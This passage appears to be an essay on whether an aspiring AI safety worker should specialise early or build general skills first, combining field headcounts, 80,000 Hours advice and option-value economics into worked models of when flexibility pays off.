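Doing the work also shows people which skills they lack, and 80,000 Hours now lists it among the best ways to build career capital. Todd did not know that concept when he co-founded the organisation. He thinks knowing it might have led him into investing instead, and that he learned more, achieved more and met more interesting people by starting a nonprofit. He would probably judge the choice differently if the nonprofit had failed.

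Sneha Revanur, another of the organisation's examples, was in high school when she began organising others against a California ballot measure that would have let algorithms determine who got bail. After voters rejected the measure, she turned the network into Encode, a youth movement that later sponsored a state law on transparency about how companies train the most advanced AI models. Her cause became much broader, but her contacts and organising experience were still useful. This supports the premise that specialised work teaches general skills, although 80,000 Hours picked the case because it turned out well.

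One danger of learning this way is that people become attached to their first agenda. After two years, an interpretability researcher may have papers, friends and a reputation that all depend on interpretability, and will find it harder to conclude that the agenda has failed. As a philosophy student, Jess Whittlestone was most interested in the philosophy of mind. 80,000 Hours reports that Whittlestone explored other careers, worked in evidence-based policy, moved into AI policy and eventually led the AI policy team at a British think tank. Todd uses this story to show that people can become fascinated by work that did not appeal to them at first. But if people come to love whatever they are good at, their enthusiasm is poor evidence that the work is important.

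Todd kept building the effective altruism movement after the call to work on AI, and now almost wishes he had followed that call. He had good reasons at the time, since community building suited his skills better, he was still very unsure about AI, and a community can switch causes. Attachment to that work may not have influenced him, but the skills people already have make staying in their current work look more reasonable.

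At the company, the graduate might lose interest in every agenda and give up on useful work altogether. 80,000 Hours thought that colleagues who care about doing good are perhaps the best protection against this. The risk at the research post is becoming too attached to one agenda, which seems easier to guard against. Before starting, the graduate could write down which results would count against the agenda and set a date to check for them with someone who works on something else.

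### Entering the field in three months

In the 2026 interview, Todd also said that people could get into operations, communications or policy jobs related to AI risk in a couple of months, even without a background in AI. According to Qureshi (2026), who interviewed him, Todd recommends that people first read eleven essential texts, take an introductory course and decide which kind of work suits them. The next steps are to ask staff at the organisations they want to join what would make them the best candidate within three months, apply widely and produce a piece of work to show employers.

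Qureshi also recommends a three-month guide by Matt Beard, an 80,000 Hours adviser who thinks efficient and driven people from many backgrounds can move into AI safety in that time. Beard reports that almost everyone he advised who found work in the field had followed its steps, but this does not show how many people followed them without finding work.

Individual experiences vary widely. In *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy*, an engineer who expected to need a few years of preparation describes finding a policy job three months after leaving software. Marais, the web designer, still had no paid contract after six months. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* draws on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders and gives a less hopeful picture of research. It reports that organisations hire very selectively because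 they lack senior researchers who can supervise newcomers, and that automation is raising the standard people have to meet.

People who get into AI safety quickly often bring skills from elsewhere. Beard warns that people without relevant experience may first need to spend a year in another job, perhaps outside AI safety, and suggests software engineering, communications or working for a member of Congress. This resembles the advice to build general skills first, but it takes one year instead of two and aims at a particular kind of job.

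Quick entry removes an excuse for delay, because a person who is ready can start now, but it also undermines the premise that specialised knowledge takes years to acquire. If a competent manager can move into AI safety operations within three months, the graduate could spend two years at the company and still enter the field soon afterwards. The two claims could both be true, since three months may be enough to get a first job while leading research or shaping policy still takes years. A graduate who hopes to lead research therefore has much more reason to start early than one who hopes to run operations.

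Long training has become riskier. *Policy career planning* points out that a person who starts a six-year doctorate assumes the field will look much the same at the end, and argues that AI has made this assumption unsafe. This counts against specialised training that becomes useful only after many years, but much less against a research post that produces useful work within two years.

Quick entry also makes specialising less risky, because an interpretability researcher whose agenda failed could move into policy as fast as an outsider. The graduate could then compare the two jobs by what they would produce and learn in each over the next two years. They would produce some safety research in the research post and learn more about management in the company job.

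The graduate should also consider which offer would be harder to get again. Many growing companies need people who can manage, write and analyse data. If supervisors are as scarce as the 23 interviews suggest, a graduate who turns down a research post with good supervision might not be offered another two years later.

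## The case for specialists in many directions, with the field as the hedge

If interpretability fails, somebody has to be ready to do other work, but it need not be the mathematics graduate. People who hold the third position would let the graduate specialise and rely on the field as the hedge, with others already specialised in policy, testing models or some agenda that few people take seriously yet.

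80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* makes the clearest case for spreading specialists across a field. Someone who treats everyone else's choices as fixed has a reason to stay flexible, so that they can fill whatever gap the others leave. But if everyone does this, the community ends up with many generalists and few experts. A software company does better with a designer, an engineer and a marketer than with three generalists, and 80,000 Hours expects the same of a community with a shared goal. It recommends a "portfolio approach", in which people list the opportunities good enough for someone in the community to take, work out how the community would ideally divide itself among them, and choose whatever brings the actual division closer to that ideal.

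This can lead people away from the problem they consider most important. Someone with a medical background might think AI is more dangerous than pandemics but still do more good by working on pandemics, where the community needs people who know biology. 80,000 Hours was unsure how far to take the argument. It suggested going one or two steps further towards specialisation, for example by spending several more years on training, and noted that many general skills were still in demand.

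### A field of 100 people

Suppose a field has 100 people and two agendas, A and B. Only one is right, and the probability that it is A is 0.6. Work on the wrong agenda is worth nothing. Output on the right one is the square root of the number of effective workers, so 100 specialists produce 10 units and 25 produce 5. Specialists cannot switch agendas. Generalists can wait to learn which agenda is right and then all join it, but each does only part of a specialist's work.

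| Plan | Output if A is right | Output if B is right | Expected output | Expected output if the news comes too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 specialists in A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 60 specialists in A, 40 in B | 7.7 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 100 people with general skills, half as productive | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| 100 people with general skills, 60% as productive | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 5.6 |

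The split beats putting everyone in A because of diminishing returns. The last 40 people to join A would add only 2.3 units if A is right, whereas the same 40 would add 6.3 in B if B is right. If output were proportional to the number of workers, putting everyone in A would yield an expected 60 units and the split only 52. With diminishing returns, the split raises the field's expected output, so it is justified even without risk aversion. *Against philanthropic diversification* argues that wanting to avoid doing little good is a bad reason to diversify, but the split here does not depend on that reason.

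Whether general skills do better than the split depends mainly on how productive generalists are. The best possible split, about 69 to 31, yields just over 7.2, and generalists match it if they are 52 per cent as productive as specialists. If the probability that A is right were 0.9, they would have to be 82 per cent as productive. General skills are therefore a better hedge when the field has little idea which agenda is right. Their advantage also depends on people learning in time which agenda that is. In the last column nobody does, so the generalists have to divide themselves 60/40 as well, and they do worse than the specialists.

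The example underrates specialists because it doesn't let them switch agendas, as real ones can. If those in the wrong agenda switch once they learn which one matters, and then do 30 per cent as much as a specialist, the best plan is to start with about 86 people in A and 14 in B. The expected output is then 8.2, which is more than people with general skills produce even if they are 60 per cent as productive as specialists. If those who switch are at least 44 per cent as productive as a specialist, everyone should start in A. A field therefore has less need to spread its people across agendas beforehand if they can retrain easily.

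The square-root assumption makes small agendas look too productive. It implies that one researcher alone produces a tenth as much as 100 together, so moving a single person from A to B raises expected output from 6.0 to 6.4. Real agendas may need a team, a supervisor and a lot of computing power before they produce anything. If so, a small field should back fewer agendas.

### Where AI safety researchers work

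*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 on policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. In its list of technical organisations, 122 people work at those devoted to interpretability, 100 at those that evaluate models, and 82 at those working on the safety of language models. AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely out of models that may be working against their developers, has 11. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed agents, has eight. Another 190 people are in a miscellaneous category. The field's specialists are therefore spread across several agendas, and those in policy offer some protection if governments start to make the important decisions.

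The figures are rough. The count puts each organisation in only one category, so all 40 people at Anthropic fall under interpretability, although *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (Arb Research, 2025) also lists an Anthropic team for control. One reader inferred from repeated upward revisions to past figures that the true numbers might be 50 to 100 per cent higher. The definition of the field is also open to dispute. Arb Research puts more than 500 people, "in some sense", on iterative alignment, which means adjusting models by optimising their output. Most of the leading companies do this work when they train models. If it counts as safety research, this approach employs nearly as many people as the other count includes for all of technical AI safety.

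*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that interpretability and related work fell from 55.9 per cent of AI safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 per cent in 2025. Over the same period, robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18 to 60 per cent, and agent foundations fell from 17.6 to 0.6 per cent. Shares for years with fewer than 50 papers are unstable, and publication shares don't show what people know how to do. But both sources suggest that very few people still work on agent foundations, so the field would have little to build on if that agenda turned out to be right.

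That doesn't prove the field has neglected it. When output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, the best division of researchers is in proportion to the square of each agenda's probability of being right. Having 122 people in interpretability and eight in agent foundations would be ideal if interpretability were about four times as likely to be the right agenda. The ratio in the 2025 papers, 54 to one, would be ideal if it were about seven times as likely. Many researchers would accept odds like these. The shift in papers followed the arrival of chat models, which gave researchers good reasons to change what they studied.

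### Herding

A field can crowd into one agenda without anyone imitating anyone else. If each of the 100 people picks the agenda that is more likely to be right, they all pick A and get the worst result in the table. Imitation can make things worse by drawing people to the agenda that is less likely to be right.

Ngo wanted most graduates to build career capital outside the effective altruism movement, and he warned its members about "overcoordination towards a small set of options". He thought that communities form around a shared idea of what is cool, and that careful arguments lose much of their detail as they become community norms. He wanted people in a wide range of industries, partly to spot opportunities the movement would otherwise miss and to keep skills it had mistakenly steered its members away from. But he also said that the movement's greatest strength was its ability to coordinate.

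The portfolio approach deals with crowding by favouring good options that others neglect. In a field with 90 people in A and 10 in B, one more person adds twice as much expected output in B, even though B is less likely to be right. *The train to crazy town* similarly argues that going "all in" on a neglected charitable cause may be the best way to diversify what society as a whole supports. For the graduate, this is a reason to be less eager for the interpretability post, since interpretability is the largest of the named specialisms in the 2025 count. It is a reason to prefer a research post in an agenda that is nearly as promising and has far fewer people, if the graduate can find one, but not a reason to take the company job.

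Few people can work on a neglected agenda without a funder who believes in it. Coefficient Giving supplies most effective altruist funding, according to 80,000 Hours, which would like to see more variety among funders. Coefficient Giving was 80,000 Hours' largest funder as of 2023, and it paid for Arb Research's review of the field. Redwood Research employs 10 of the 11 people counted under AI control. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. A small specialism could therefore lose most of its people if one funder changed its mind.

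A single funder can back several views. Coefficient Giving practises what it calls worldview diversification, putting substantial resources behind every worldview it finds highly plausible, partly to avoid rapidly diminishing returns. This spreads its money over different causes, but the funder could still favour one agenda within AI safety.

New donors might help, but their wealth is likely to come from AI. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares, and Anthropic has since done so. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the field's main existing donors are heavily invested in AI too. A crash in AI shares could then cut the budgets of every agenda at once, however well the field had spread its people. One commenter on Chen's questions thought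 this might not matter, because money would be worth much less in that world.

Training can also narrow the field. Fellows usually work on projects that senior researchers propose, and Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* treats each project as a bet on what the next generation should learn. Topaz and colleagues expected research fellowships in 2026 to take about twice as many people as the 2025 count found in the whole field. If even a quarter of those fellows stay, the mentors who choose the projects will have a large influence on how researchers are divided among specialties.

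### Choosing without a planner

Nobody assigns AI safety researchers to agendas, and some doubt that anyone should try to work out how many each agenda needs. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Lawsen (2023) argued that people deciding on a doctorate should think more about whether it suits them than about when powerful AI will arrive. A reader replied that the community should ideally estimate how many of its members ought to do doctorates, and that if powerful AI were forecast to arrive sooner, fewer people should start one, and only those whom it suited especially well. Lawsen, then a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, thought it was usually not sensible to allocate talent by first deciding what fraction of people should do what, but admitted that he had given no argument for this. The reader's answer returned to forecasts and did not address planning.

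Another reader still suggested how to divide people between scenarios. If powerful AI were equally likely to arrive within ten years, somewhat later or much later, the best split might be 70 per cent of people on the first case and 15 per cent on each of the others, because the community can have more influence if AI comes soon. A planner would therefore have to estimate how much people could achieve in each case as well as how likely it was.

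80,000 Hours has suggested an ideal division of the whole effective altruism community's resources across problem areas: 40 per cent to the most effective area, 23 per cent to the next one or two, 12 per cent to research on priorities, 15 per cent to neglected areas that might become the most important, and 10 per cent to areas with a high chance of success. It warned that any of these figures could easily change by ten percentage points or more.

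Lawsen's doubt is a good objection to quotas, but a weaker one to people looking at how the field is divided before choosing a specialism. The graduate doesn't need to know the ideal number of interpretability researchers to notice that one specialism has 122 people and another has 11. But if every newcomer reads the same count and heads for the smallest specialism, it will soon be crowded, and people who take years to train will arrive after the gap has closed. 80,000 Hours concedes that the future distribution of skills is what matters, and people can only guess at that. Counts of people in training would therefore be more useful than counts of people at work.

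### Who bears the loss

In the 60/40 split, each of the 40 people in B has a 60 per cent chance of having specialised in something worthless. The field comes out ahead on average, but that may not console them. Ngo compared their position with hits-based giving, in which a donor funds many risky projects and expects most of them to fail. Someone who has given a career to one of those projects cannot dismiss its failure as the donor can, especially in a community that awards status for how much good people have done. He wanted such communities to say explicitly that people whose bets fail are still welcome and valued.

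*Rethinking the value of working on AI safety* suggests that people early in their careers should also diversify individually, by earning to give or by choosing a "meta" career that supports other people's work. Andrew, in *An inner debate on risk aversion and systemic change*, counters that one person's contribution is too small a part of the whole for its returns to diminish much. This is right about a person's effect on the world, so the graduate could reasonably specialise completely while the field spreads out. But the argument doesn't apply to the graduate's own finances or reputation.

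People who bear the whole loss when their agenda fails tend to choose popular agendas, where jobs are plentiful and failure is less embarrassing because everyone else failed too. For the field to work as a hedge, it therefore has to share that loss, for instance by paying people to retrain. Some help already exists, such as a new course in Washington for technical people moving into policy, listed in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026).

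### Noticing a reversal and moving people

If A fails, having some specialists in B protects the field only a little if everyone in A carries on as before. Somebody has to notice that A has failed, convince the others and find them new work. 80,000 Hours suggests, as a very rough rule, that a community should spend 5 to 30 per cent of its resources on gaining information, through research or by trying new approaches. In a field of 1,100 people, that would be 55 to 330.

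In the 100-person example, letting people switch at 30 per cent of a specialist's productivity raised the best expected output from 7.2 to 8.2. Suppose that nobody would notice the reversal or manage to switch unless some of the 100 gave up research to make it possible. The field would still gain as long as this took fewer than 23 people. If those who switched were only 10 per cent as productive as specialists, the limit would be nine. So the more specialists lose by switching, the fewer people the field should employ to move them, and the more it should rely on already having people in the right places. The study that measured the pivot penalty, the fall in the impact of research as it moves further from a scientist's earlier work, also recommends keeping a diverse set of scientists.

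Moving people takes mostly general skills, such as managing, teaching, raising money and running programmes. These skills help the field only when combined with specialised work. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives the example of events, which attract nobody without marketing, while marketers need events to advertise. A field therefore needs generalists and specialists in roughly the right ratio. If managers are as scarce as Topaz and colleagues believe, the company job could be a good way for the graduate to contribute to the hedge, provided they come back.

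People with only general skills find it harder to notice a reversal, because they have to judge whether a research agenda has failed. Specialists can judge their own agenda but may be attached to it, so the most useful people are probably those who know two or more, and they may be rare. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) analyses 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and finds that over 80 per cent of collaborations stay within one of the two communities, while 5 per cent of the papers account for more than 85 per cent of the links between the communities. Technical agendas may be less divided from each other than safety is from ethics, but if the links between agendas depend on equally few people, the field could lose its ability to compare them when a handful of researchers change jobs.

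Specialists can help by reporting what they find. 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* (2016) advises people in a community to take jobs partly to gain information and share it. Two years of failed interpretability research would be a loss for the graduate, but a clear published account of why it failed could save many others from spending years on the same idea. Employers and funders would have to reward such accounts, because a researcher who expects to lose a grant by admitting failure has a strong reason to keep quiet.

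## How to calculate what flexibility is worth

Even in a field that spreads its specialists well, each person has to decide how much to give up for flexibility. Economists have worked on decisions like this since the 1960s, first for schooling and later for land and factories. We can use their methods to calculate how likely a reversal has to be before the mathematics graduate should take the company job.

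### Schooling as an option

Weisbrod's *Education and Investment in Human Capital* (1962) argued that economists had undervalued schooling because they counted only the extra earnings of people who stopped at each level. Someone who finishes high school also gains the chance to go to college. Weisbrod valued this chance by taking the return on college above what the money would earn elsewhere, weighting it by the cost of college relative to high school, and multiplying it by the probability of going.

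In 1962, Weisbrod used "option value" to mean the extra return that schooling brings by making further schooling possible. High school by itself returned about 14 per cent to white men in American cities in 1939. College returned 9 per cent to those who graduated, compared with an assumed 5 per cent for other investments. It cost 2.7 times as much as high school, and 24 per cent of male high-school graduates completed it. The chance to go to college therefore added (9 − 5) × 2.7 × 0.24 = 2.6 percentage points to the return on high school. Those who started college and dropped out added another 0.8, bringing the total to 17.4 per cent. The same method raised the return on elementary school from 35 to 54 per cent, because so much more schooling could follow it. Two years later, Weisbrod used "option value" in a different sense, which later economists tied to risk aversion.

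He also described education as a hedge against new technology that makes skills obsolete, and inferred that a general academic curriculum is better than early specialisation. His figures don't support that inference, because they show what another stage of schooling is worth, and a specialised course can lead to further stages too. He cited data showing that people with more schooling receive more training at work, but this doesn't show that general schooling makes retraining easier.

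The method is still useful to the graduate because it values a job partly by the work it could lead to and how likely the graduate is to go on to that work. *The Three Axes of Success* (Meng-Chi Chen, 2026) proposes measuring a person's options by the number of career moves they could make without losing career capital. That count would favour the company job, but access to ten kinds of work is worth little more than access to one if the graduate would never want the other nine.

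### Waiting before an irreversible choice

A planner who regrets cutting down a forest cannot put it back, whereas a student who regrets finishing high school has only lost some time. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) show what this difference implies. Henry's example was a motorway around Paris that would run through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

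*Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) gives a simplified version of Arrow and Fisher's model. For example, suppose that developing a piece of land yields 2 this year, and after that either a gain of 10 or a loss of 6, with equal probability. Developing now is worth 2 + 5 − 3 = 4 on average. An owner who waits gives up the 2 but develops next year only if the news is good, so waiting is worth 5 on average. A planner who used only the average future return would value waiting at 5 − 3 = 2, and would develop at once. The planner undervalues waiting by 3, which is the quasi-option value and equals the possible loss of 6 multiplied by its probability.

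If the land yielded 4 this year instead of 2, developing now would be worth 6 and waiting would still be worth 5. The owner should then develop now, even though the quasi-option value would still be 3. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an action can be worth taking even though it is irreversible.

They also distinguish between news that arrives whatever people do and news that people get only by acting. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil, which strengthens the case for drilling. How much depends on the number of wells it needs to drill to find out. If one exploratory well is enough, the company can wait before developing the rest of the field. Likewise, the graduate might learn nearly as much about their talent for interpretability from a project lasting a few months as from two years in the post.

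*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) applies the idea of waiting to business decisions about building factories, hiring people or developing products. In an example from *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990), a firm can build a widget factory for $800 that will make one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now yields an expected gain of $300 after the cost of the factory.

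If the firm waits a year, it will build only if the price rises, which gives it a 50 per cent chance of paying $800 for a factory worth $1,650. Half of the $850 gain, discounted for a year, is $386, so the freedom to wait is worth $86. Selling widgets in advance at a fixed price would protect the firm against a fall in price but would not remove the reason to wait.

If the factory cost less than about $642, the firm should build at once, because the sales lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit of avoiding a mistake. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* gives the general rule that one should invest only when the loss from waiting exceeds the expected value of what one would learn. The graduate therefore has less reason to wait before entering a field that takes a year to learn than before starting a six-year doctorate.

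The land and factory problems developed in separate literatures, but Fisher showed that they are formally equivalent. Both lead to the option value formula given earlier.

### Where a career differs from a factory

*Real Options and Human Capital Investment* (Jacobs, 2007) applies Dixit and Pindyck's model to higher education. Firms can resell office equipment and trucks at a loss, but nobody can sell a degree or recover the years it took. This makes waiting more attractive for skills than for many other investments. In the model, people enrol only if they expect a higher return than they would otherwise demand, which Jacobs suggests may help explain why degrees pay so well.

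However, people can reuse skills that they cannot sell. A steel plant can only make steel, whereas an interpretability researcher who moves to another technical agenda can still write code and design experiments. A person loses less by switching if the new work uses more of what they already know.

Jacobs also distinguishes timing options from growth options. A timing option is the chance to invest later, after learning more, and it makes people slower to invest. A growth option is the right to enter a further stage, which people get only by completing the current one, and it makes them willing to accept a lower return now. The value Weisbrod found in high school came from growth options. The company job gives the graduate a timing option on interpretability and growth options in management. The research post gives growth options in technical research. People who cite option value to argue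 for general skills often leave these out.

Unlike a firm that just keeps its money when it postpones a factory, the graduate who postpones specialising would spend two years learning to manage people. If this improves their later work, the improvement counts as extra output, not as option value.

### Choosing between general and specialised skills

*Uncertainty and the specificity of human capital* (Gervais, Livshits and Meh, 2008) models how young workers choose between specialised and general skills. Specialised skills are useful at only one firm, while general skills are less productive but useful at every firm. When a firm hires workers, it has only a signal of its own future productivity. Once firms learn their actual productivity, workers with general skills can move to those that turned out to be productive, but specialised workers cannot.

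A firm compares the average productivity it can expect from a specialist with that of a generalist, who will always end up somewhere productive. If the firm's productivity will be 10 with probability 0.6 and 4 otherwise, the average is 7.6, or 76 per cent of 10. Relying partly on generalists then makes sense only if they are more than 76 per cent as productive as specialists. If the probability of 10 were 0.9, the average would be 9.4 and generalists would need to be more than 94 per cent as productive. The case for general skills therefore weakens as people get better at predicting which work will matter.

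In the same model, if the signals suddenly stop being informative, an economy with many specialists produces less because they are stuck in the wrong firms, while an economy of generalists is unaffected. The economists suggest this could help explain why Japan, where skills were unusually specific to one firm, prospered for decades and then stagnated. They call their account stylised, and one country's history is a weak test of it.

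They also proved that nobody in the model should acquire a mixture of the two kinds of skill. If two workers are each half specialised and half general, and both have to leave their firm, each takes only the general half of their skills. If one is fully specialised and the other fully general, the generalist can leave with all their skills while the specialist continues to work productively. This supports dividing a field into specialists and generalists, but it depends on the assumption that specialised skills are worthless everywhere else.

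Another assumption is that firms sign binding long-term contracts and that insurers cover the losses of firms that do badly. If firms could break their promises, nobody in the model would acquire specialised skills. The graduate's two-year research contract offers no comparable protection.

### A model of two careers

The following model compares specialising now with acquiring general skills first. A specialist trains for one year and then produces one unit of useful work a year. With probability p, a reversal after year 3 makes the earlier work worthless and forces the specialist to retrain for two years. A generalist trains for three years, sees whether the reversal has happened, spends a year specialising in the right area, and then produces one unit a year.

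| | Year 1 | Years 2–3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Years 6–8 | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, no reversal | training | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Specialist, reversal | training | 2, lost | retraining | retraining | 3 | 3 |
| Generalist | general training | general training | specialising | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The specialist produces 7 units with probability 1 − p and 3 units with probability p, so their expected output is 7(1 − p) + 3p = 7 − 4p. The generalist produces 4 units either way. General training has the higher expected output only if 4 is greater than 7 − 4p, so p must exceed 0.75.

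The threshold is easy to calculate for other numbers. If S is what the specialist produces without a reversal, R what the specialist produces with one, and G what the generalist produces in either case, then

threshold = (S − G) / (S − R)

The numerator is the loss from general training if no reversal happens, here 3 units. The denominator is the specialist's loss from a reversal, here 4 units, two from lost work and two from years of retraining.

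Over 20 years the specialist produces 19 units without a reversal and 15 with one, and the generalist produces 16. Each figure has risen by 12, so the differences between them and the threshold stay the same. A longer career doesn't by itself favour general training, because in this version the specialist recovers completely. A very short career rules out general training, because a generalist with only four years of useful work left would spend all four in training.

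The threshold is lower if specialists who switch are less effective in every later year, say by 40 per cent. Over 8 years, the three productive years after retraining then yield 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 units, so the threshold is (7 − 4) / (7 − 1.8) = 0.58. Over 20 years, the 15 productive years yield 9 units instead of 15, and the threshold falls to (19 − 16) / (19 − 9) = 0.30.

Evidence on researchers who change direction is the most direct test of whether a 40 per cent loss is realistic, but wages offer a rough comparison. Kinsler and Pavan (2015) report in *The Specificity of General Human Capital* that science graduates whose jobs are unrelated to their field earn about 30 per cent less. Wages are not the same as useful research, and some of those graduates may have left science because they were not very good at it. With a loss of 30 per cent, the thresholds would be 0.61 over 8 years and 0.35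 over 20.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a beginner needs one year to learn a specialism, but a specialist needs two to learn another. The extra year could be spent finding a job, making new contacts and unlearning old habits. If specialists could retrain in one year and be as good as before, they would produce 4 units after a reversal, as many as the generalist. General training could then never be better than specialising early, however likely the reversal was.

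### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows how probable a reversal must be before general training does better than specialising. "Never" means that the specialist does at least as well even if the reversal is certain. In the first two columns of figures, specialists who switch are assumed to recover fully, and in the last two they remain 40 per cent less effective.

| Change to the model | 8 years, full recovery | 20 years, full recovery | 8 years, 40% loss | 20 years, 40% loss |
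|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Earlier work keeps half its value | never | never | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| General training raises later output by 10% | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| The reversal comes after year 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| People notice only half of reversals | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| The two areas share half their skills | never | never | 0.79 | 0.48 |

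How much value a specialist's earlier work keeps depends on what caused the reversal. If governments take over decisions from AI companies, two years of interpretability results are still true, and officials may be able to use them. But the results are worth very little if researchers find that the method behind them never measured what it seemed to measure.

An increase in later output matters much more in a long career because it applies to more productive years. Over a 20-year career, general training that made people 19 per cent more productive would be worthwhile even if a reversal were impossible. Over 8 years, the increase would have to be 75 per cent. Only the gain beyond what a specialist would have achieved in the same three years counts, because someone who spends them doing research also improves.

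The base case favours the generalist because the reversal comes just as general training ends. If it comes after year 5, the generalist has already specialised in the wrong area and, like the specialist, has to switch. The figures in the table assume that a general background makes this possible in one year, without any loss of effectiveness. If the switch took two years, as it does for the specialist, general training would never produce more than early specialisation in the version with full recovery. A reversal after year 1 would favour the specialist, who would have lost no work, would finish retraining in year 3 and would produce 5 units over 8 years, one more than the generalist.

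If nobody notices a reversal, the specialist and the generalist both go on producing worthless work, and flexibility doesn't help. But one of them may be more likely to notice. If attachment to their agenda makes specialists miss half of reversals while generalists see all of them, the 8-year threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.55. If only people inside the agenda can tell that it has failed, general training is never the better choice, because the generalist will specialise in the agenda just when others are leaving it.

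The model also gives a unit of work the same value in year 2 as in year 8. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay can mean missing key opportunities. If work done in the first four years counted double, the specialist would expect 10 − 7p over 8 years, and the threshold would rise to 0.86.

### Specialisms that overlap

Instead of the three years of general training considered so far, a person can choose a specialism that shares many skills with whatever might replace it. If two areas have half their skills in common, switching between them should take about one year instead of two, and any lasting loss of effectiveness should be about half as large. This raises every threshold, as the last row of the table shows. Over 20 years with a lasting loss, the threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.48.

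Studies of ordinary workers suggest that how much people lose by changing jobs depends on how far the skills in the two jobs overlap. In *Human capital specificity*, Poletaev and Robinson measured four basic skills in each job and looked at Americans who had lost their jobs. Wage losses were more closely associated with moving to a job that needed a different mix of skills than with changing industry or occupation as such. By this measure, a researcher who moves from interpretability to testing models might lose less than one who keeps the same job title but has to learn a different kind of mathematics.

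*The Two Faces of Worker Specialization* (Bárány and Holzheu, 2025) studied American and French workers whose firms had closed. It measured specialisation by how much the skills of a worker's last occupation differed from those needed elsewhere in the economy. More specialised workers took longer to find a new job, because few other occupations used similar skills, but they tended to earn more once they had one. For France, the paper's model suggests that the disadvantages slightly outweigh the advantages on average, and the harm was greatest for workers with lower skills. AI safety researchers are a very different group, but specialising would also be safer for them if groups working on several related agendas were hiring.

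Mixing skills can also be worthwhile, contrary to the result of Gervais and colleagues. *Human Capital Portfolios* (Silos and Smith, 2015) compared the subjects in which American students had earned college credits with their later occupations and earnings. Those who had spread their credits across subjects earned more if they later changed occupation, while those who had concentrated them earned more if they stayed. Mixing was wasteful in Gervais and colleagues' model because the specialised half of a worker's skills was worthless after a move, but when two areas share skills, the shared part is productive in both.

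A third career added to the model shows how this can beat both extremes. Someone trains for one year in an overlapping specialism, one that shares skills with the likely alternative. Because part of the training is on skills that are not specific to the agenda, this person produces only 0.9 units a year. After a reversal they need one year to retrain and continue to produce 0.9. The narrow specialist produces 1 unit a year but needs two years to switch and is then 40 per cent less effective. All three would expect the following output:

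| Probability of a reversal | Narrow, 8 years | Overlapping, 8 years | General, 8 years | Narrow, 20 years | Overlapping, 20 years | General, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 16.3 | 16.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 0.7 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 15.2 | 16.0 |

Over 8 years, the overlapping specialism is the best of the three if the probability of a reversal is between 0.28 and 0.85. The person starts useful work after one year, instead of four with general training, and loses much less in a reversal than with the narrow specialism. But they give up a tenth of each year's output, and this loss adds up over a long career, so over 20 years the overlapping specialism is best only if the probability is between 0.26 and 0.41. If they gave up a twentieth instead, the 20-year range would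 be 0.13 to 0.72.

The value of flexibility depends on how much a job's skills overlap with the work that might turn out to matter instead. An interpretability job that involves a lot of model testing might protect the graduate well against the failure of one interpretability method, but it would help much less if the important work moved into government. A technical job that involves explaining results to officials would be better preparation for that.

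Moves may also be easier in one direction than the other. *Consumption and Investment with Multiple Job-Switching Opportunities (2026)* models a person who can change jobs repeatedly before retirement, with switching costs that may depend on the direction of the move. The value of a move then depends on which moves remain possible afterwards. If a technical researcher can move into policy more easily than a policy specialist can move into research, a person who finds both equally promising should start in research. The career model allows only one reversal, so it leaves out this advantage of a first job that keeps several others within reach.

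### What the graduate has to estimate

To replace these invented numbers with their own, a reader needs to estimate:

- the probability that another area will overtake the chosen one, and that they will find out in time to act;
- the number of years in which their work could still be useful;
- how long they would need to learn the specialism now, and how long to switch to another later;
- how effective they would be after switching, compared with someone who had been in the new area all along;
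- how much of their earlier work would still be useful after a reversal;
- how much more productive general training would make them than the same time spent in the specialism.

Forecasts of AI progress leave the number of useful years very uncertain. Someone who thinks that 8 and 20 years are equally likely should average the outputs for the two cases and calculate a single threshold from those averages. With a lasting loss of 40 per cent, the specialist then expects 13 units without a reversal and 5.4 with one, and the generalist expects 10, which gives a threshold of 0.39. Averaging the separate thresholds, 0.58 for 8 years and 0.30 for 20 years, would wrongly give 0.44. The correct threshold is closer to the 20-year figure because more work is at stake in the longer career.

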